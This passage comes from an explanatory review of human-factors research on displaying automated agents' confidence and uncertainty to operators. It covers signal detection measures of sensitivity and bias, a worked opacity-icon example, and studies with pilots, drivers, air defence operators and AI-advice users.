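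Signal detection theory, which supplied the terms for proper use and misuse, also offers a way to separate good judgement from mere willingness to accept. It starts from two proportions. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, which is the rate of proper use. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, so the rate of correct rejection is 1 − F. Then

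sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is zero when operators accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, whatever that rate is. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

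The average rates in Mercado and colleagues' vehicle-planning experiment correspond to a sensitivity of roughly 0.8 with the basic plan and 2.1 with the fullest display. People judged the plans more accurately with the fullest display but were no more willing to accept them.

### An example with three levels of opacity

Suppose a display shows equal numbers of forecasts as solid, half-faded and faint icons, and these turn out to be right 90, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. The operator either acts on a forecast or plans as if it were wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Accepting everything gives

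(90 + 60 + 30) / 3 = 60 per cent correct

while rejecting the faint forecasts gives

(90 + 60 + 70) / 3 ≈ 73 per cent correct.

Now suppose the agent can't tell its good forecasts from its bad ones, so that every level is really right 60 per cent of the time. Rejecting the faint forecasts then gives

(60 + 60 + 40) / 3 ≈ 53 per cent correct.

The operator reads the icons perfectly in both cases, but the display can only be as good as the agent's own estimates. The table shows this for 300 forecasts, 180 right and 120 wrong.

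| Is opacity informative? | What the operator rejects | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Nothing | 100% | 100% | 60% | 0 | Extreme |
| Yes | Faint | 83% | 42% | 73% | 1.18 | −0.38 |
| Yes | Faint and half-faded | 50% | 8% | 67% | 1.38 | +0.69 |
| No | Faint | 67% | 67% | 53% | 0 | −0.43 |

The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, so researchers adjust such rates slightly. The zero in the first row means that the operator isn't discriminating at all.

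Rejecting the half-faded forecasts as well gives the highest sensitivity but fewer correct choices, because the operator rejects too many right forecasts. Whether that is a mistake depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong forecast is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the operator should accept a forecast only when the chance that it is right exceeds *k* / (1 + *k*). With *k* at 3, that threshold is 75 per cent, and half-faded forecasts fall below it. Counting each rejected right forecast as 1 unit of harm, the total is 180 units for an operator who rejects only faint forecasts (50 × 3 + 30) and 120 for one who also rejects half-faded ones (10 × 3 + 90).

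The example suits a forecast such as "the aircraft will arrive within ten minutes" better than a recommendation between two plans. An agent that gave one plan only a 30 per cent chance of being right would recommend the other. If its estimates are sound, its confidence in the plan it recommends never falls below 50 per cent, and an operator who rejects all its low-confidence recommendations will usually do worse than one who accepts them. Low confidence is then mainly a reason to check the recommendation, or to be careful when a mistake would be serious.

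### Pilots, drivers and the system's changing confidence

Some of the best evidence for showing a system's confidence comes from a study of pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using a neural-network aid to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current advice.

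The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The reduction in stalls is a stronger result than a rise in trust, because the aid was supposed to prevent stalls.

The comparison also shows the weakness of a single overall accuracy figure. In the three-level example, an operator who knows only that the agent is right 60 per cent of the time cannot pick out the faint forecasts. An overall figure can also do harm. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment by Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) in which more than 600 people without medical training looked for cancer in mammograms. Most had help from software that marked suspicious areas and was accurate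 in 33, 66 or 83 per cent of trials. Telling people the figure did not reduce the number of cancers they missed, but it lowered their sensitivity to cancer and, for the two less accurate versions, made them report cancer more often when there was none.

McGuirl and Sarter's pilots got better results, but Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that many of them reported simply disagreeing with the aid whenever its confidence was low. This led to disuse, because they rejected the aid's correct advice whenever it was unsure.

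Driving studies have also found benefits. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, put drivers in a simulated automated car and gave them other tasks. Some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain, and others saw none. When the automation failed, those with the symbol had a longer time to collision, meaning more seconds left before a crash if nothing changed. They also trusted the system more, even though they knew more about its fallibility.

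Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a finer scale of seven bars, shown among the car's instruments. Drivers who had the bars took over faster and could spend longer on other tasks. Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, likewise found that showing uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust and take over more safely. Eye tracking showed that they changed where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But the visual display in this study significantly increased workload and, unlike the seven bars, interfered with other tasks.

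Time to collision during a failure measures only what happened when the automation was wrong. Drivers who took over at the slightest doubt would do well on this measure, even if most of their takeovers were unnecessary. The same caution would have a drawback for an operator at the coastal base, because each needless switch to Plan B sends a slower vehicle.

### More caution without better judgement

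Air defence operators became more cautious in this way. The prototype by Riveiro and colleagues used lines of varying thickness, semi-transparent circles for uncertain positions, and a number from 0 to 1 for the quality of each track. In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), they report testing it with 22 experienced air traffic operators, only some of whom saw these marks.

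Operators who saw the uncertainty marks called more objects hostile or suspect and gave them higher priorities. The marks had no significant effect on correct detections, misses, false alarms, workload, speed or confidence. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when they are uncertain and safety is at stake, which would be a change in bias. However, the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate gain in sensitivity.

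The earlier air traffic study by Bass and colleagues is more encouraging, but it compared ways of showing uncertainty only with one another, so it can't establish how much any of them improves on a display that omits uncertainty.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft measured sensitivity and bias directly, in a task much like the Army's. They had 131 students choose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, weighing arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant a 90 or 60 per cent chance of being right, and the labels were accurate.

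| Missions | Hit rate | Correct rejection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without labels | 88% | 73% | 1.99 | −0.31 |
| Group with labels, all missions | 89% | 72% | 1.98 | −0.33 |
| "Highly confident" only | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |
| "Somewhat confident" only | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |

The labels made no overall difference, although students used them, accepting more of the advice labelled "highly confident", right or wrong, and less of the advice labelled "somewhat confident". Their sensitivity didn't differ significantly between the two labels. Students also took longer over the "somewhat confident" missions and found them more demanding, so that label may have made them check more without making them better at checking.

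This result is less damning than it looks, because accurate labels could hardly have helped in this task. A student who accepted all the highly confident advice and rejected the rest would have been right on 65 per cent of missions, compared with 75 per cent for one who accepted everything. The best use of the labels is to shift one's bias. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the advice has a chance *p* of being right, signal detection theory gives the best bias as

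c = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / d′

With a sensitivity of 2, that is about −1.1 for highly confident advice and −0.2 for somewhat confident advice. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a student who did this perfectly would choose correctly on about 89 per cent of missions, compared with up to 87 per cent without the labels. Even ideal users would gain only a percentage point or two, unless the labels also prompted them to catch more errors.

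Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment has a similar limit. Fifty-six students steered a ship to avoid a collision and could follow or reject an aid's advice about which way to turn. Half of them saw the aid's confidence as a percentage. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. When the aid was wrong, students who saw its confidence followed its advice 61 per cent of the time and the others 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

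The percentages also understated how much the aid's accuracy varied. They ranged from 65 to 80 per cent, while the advice was right 59 per cent of the time on the hardest problems and 100 per cent of the time on the easiest. Students therefore had little reason to see 65 per cent as a warning. They may not have needed one, since across both groups they followed the aid on 81 per cent of easy problems and 64 per cent of hard ones. A designer who matched the range of opacity to the real range of accuracy would give operators more information about which forecasts to trust.

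Studies of simpler judgements have had mixed results too. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which an aid helped people decide whether a picture had more blue or orange dots. People used the aid no better when it gave the strength of its evidence as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. But Wiczorek and Manzey found benefits from alarms with a middle setting, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". An intermediate alarm prompts people to check, which a percentage beside an answer may not do.

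### What the reviews of agent transparency add

Reviews of agent transparency are more positive than the experiments on confidence alone. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 controlled experiments. Pharmer and colleagues say it concludes that transparency generally helps people and automation work together. They also describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, but also increased people's dependence on automation.

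These averages are weak evidence about the effect of fading an aircraft. In the studies behind them, transparency includes raw data, explanations of how the software works and confidence ratings. If explanations provide most of the benefit, the average will be positive even if confidence ratings have no effect. For example, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment varied both the labels and how much students could see of the software's reasoning and projections. For students without labels, the fuller display raised sensitivity from 1.79 to 2.18.

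Nearly all of that gain came from accepting more good advice. The hit rate rose from 85 to 91 per cent, while correct rejection of bad advice rose only from 72 to 73 per cent. Students could see the software's mistakes in the fuller display, for instance as a missing symbol for rain on a vehicle's route, but they caught hardly any more of them. Tatasciore and colleagues report the same tendency to agree in several earlier studies. In one of them, by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency reduced both correct rejection and sensitivity. Among the IMPACT students, however, correct rejection rose by 26 percentage points between Mercado and colleagues' simplest and fullest displays.

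One possible reason is that the IMPACT students could find the missing information in their messages, while students in the later task had to find an error by comparing the software's calculations with the map for thirty seconds or less at a time. This is speculative, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

The benefit of an explanation may also depend on whether it accompanies a recommendation. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when the software also recommended a vehicle. They had expected it to help most when people had to decide without advice.

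The strongest warning about agents comes from Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three studies of licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Making automation visible appeared to help in the first two studies, which concerned local components such as controllers and interlocks. It did not in the third, where the automation took over whole procedures and had its own agent displays. The third study is the closest to an agent that plans missions.

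### Letting operators choose how much they see

Operators who skim information that is always on the screen might read it more carefully if they had to ask for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using two experiments with the vehicle task. Students could open the software's reasoning and projections for any mission. The researchers compared this with always showing the details and never showing them.

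The 73 students in the first experiment opened the details on 39 per cent of missions, and the 88 in the second on 43 per cent, even though doing so caused no delay or clutter. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never opened them. Students in the first experiment opened them on missions they rated as harder, with an average difficulty of 5.5 out of 10 compared with 3.9 for the rest. But they opened them about as often on low-risk missions as on high-risk ones, where a mistake cost them more of their bonus.

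Letting participants choose whether to see the details did not make their decisions more accurate. In the first experiment, students accepted 91 per cent of good advice when they could choose, 92 per cent when they always had the details and 88 per cent when they never did. Sensitivity did not differ significantly. Students also reported a higher workload when they could choose, perhaps because they had to decide whether to look.

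The test was not quite fair to the idea, because even the fixed details failed to improve sensitivity in the first experiment, and choosing among unhelpful details can't help. The researchers suggest that mixing missions with and without details kept students from developing a routine for reading them, and in the second experiment they put the two kinds of mission in separate blocks. When they pooled the results of their work with this task, fixed details improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload.

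This result is a reason not to hide the uncertainty warning behind a click. An operator who thinks a mission is easy won't ask whether the forecast is doubtful, and that is when a warning would be most useful. It might be better to keep a brief sign of doubt on the aircraft's icon and let the operator click to see the reason.

### Recent experiments with AI advice

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 studied AI advice in general rather than vehicles, and their results are again mixed. The most favourable results come from *Engaging with AI* (2025), in which people first worked with AI suggestions alone and then with an additional aid. Showing the AI's confidence made people agree with it more when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Practice probably doesn't explain this improvement, because a chart of the AI's past performance didn't produce it.

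In *Trusting AI*, Reyes, Batmaz and Kersten-Oertel (2025) studied some of the same visual variables as the Army, showing uncertainty through size, saturation and opacity. Their 147 online participants chose moves in still scenes from Pac-Man, Minesweeper and a football game, with and without the AI's uncertainty displayed. Displaying uncertainty increased trust for 58 per cent of participants with negative attitudes to AI, although only 31 per cent of this group found it useful. Size had the greatest effect on trust and on people's confidence in their decisions.

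The researchers measured trust, confidence and how often people changed their decisions. Because a change may be for better or worse, these results aren't evidence that showing uncertainty through size helps people choose well.

Operators' confidence in their own decisions isn't a reliable guide either. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), specialists worked with forecasts in three designs. They were significantly less confident in their decisions when the forecast was shown with its uncertainty (p = 0.011), and adding a record of past forecasts didn't restore their confidence. But confidence had no significant relation to how well they performed the task (p = 0.232). The group seems to have been small, so the study may have missed a weak relation. In any case, a planner who feels less sure about a doubtful forecast has understood it, and removing the uncertainty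 to make planners feel better would hide the fact that the forecast is doubtful.

The level of detail also affects how much people rely on the AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with a language model, marked uncertainty on single tokens (words or parts of words), on the relations stated in an answer, or on the answer as a whole. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more without making them better at finding its errors, perhaps because they thought the unmarked words were more reliable than they were. With marks on relations, people clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI and its statements of uncertainty.

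A vehicle display could have the same effect. The faint aircraft icon should prompt the operator to look for a wind report, but an operator who thinks the fading already accounts for the wind may not look for one, leaving nobody but the agent to assess its forecasts.

Showing uncertainty also does little to help people who can't resolve it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which decisions did not improve, because users struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence. It also reports that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. Unless operators have information the agent lacks, such as from a window, a radio or a newer weather report, they can only guess whether to overrule it.

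### Weighing the costs

*Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, a thesis covering several fields, concludes that transparency can improve performance and the calibration of trust, but may also add work and slow decisions. The time operators spend on uncertainty displays may still be worthwhile if it goes to the right cases. In Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment, students decided more slowly when the software was only somewhat confident and faster when it was highly confident, and the group with labels took no longer overall than the group without. This argument for the displays fails when a system is unsure about nearly everything.

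*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that how much people benefit from the extra information may depend on how well they can control their attention, and that this has implications for training and choosing operators. It is also a reason to test displays on distracted people.

The second drawback is that operators trust correct advice less. The students rejected 13 per cent of good advice shown with moderate confidence, compared with 9 per cent of good advice shown with high confidence. Their extra caution still helped on balance. Per 100 missions with moderately confident advice, 60 with good advice and 40 with bad, it meant rejecting about 2.4 more good plans and catching 4 more bad ones. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots went further and rejected all low-confidence advice, which helps only if the advice is wrong often enough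 or its mistakes are serious enough. Operators therefore need to know, at least roughly, what success rate each level of opacity represents, because they should respond differently if "faint" means 60 per cent than if it means 30 per cent.

The question of over-reliance is harder to answer, partly because even an operator who uses confidence well will accept some bad plans. Students caught only 64 per cent of the bad plans that the software recommended with high confidence. On the figures above, an ideal student would have caught even fewer, about 46 per cent, because checking hard for rare errors means rejecting too many good plans. If accepting a bad plan were nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the same formula would put the best bias at zero, and the ideal student would catch about 84 per cent. So when a confident mistake could kill people, the operator should treat a solid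 icon with much the same suspicion as a recommendation shown without confidence from an agent that is right half the time.
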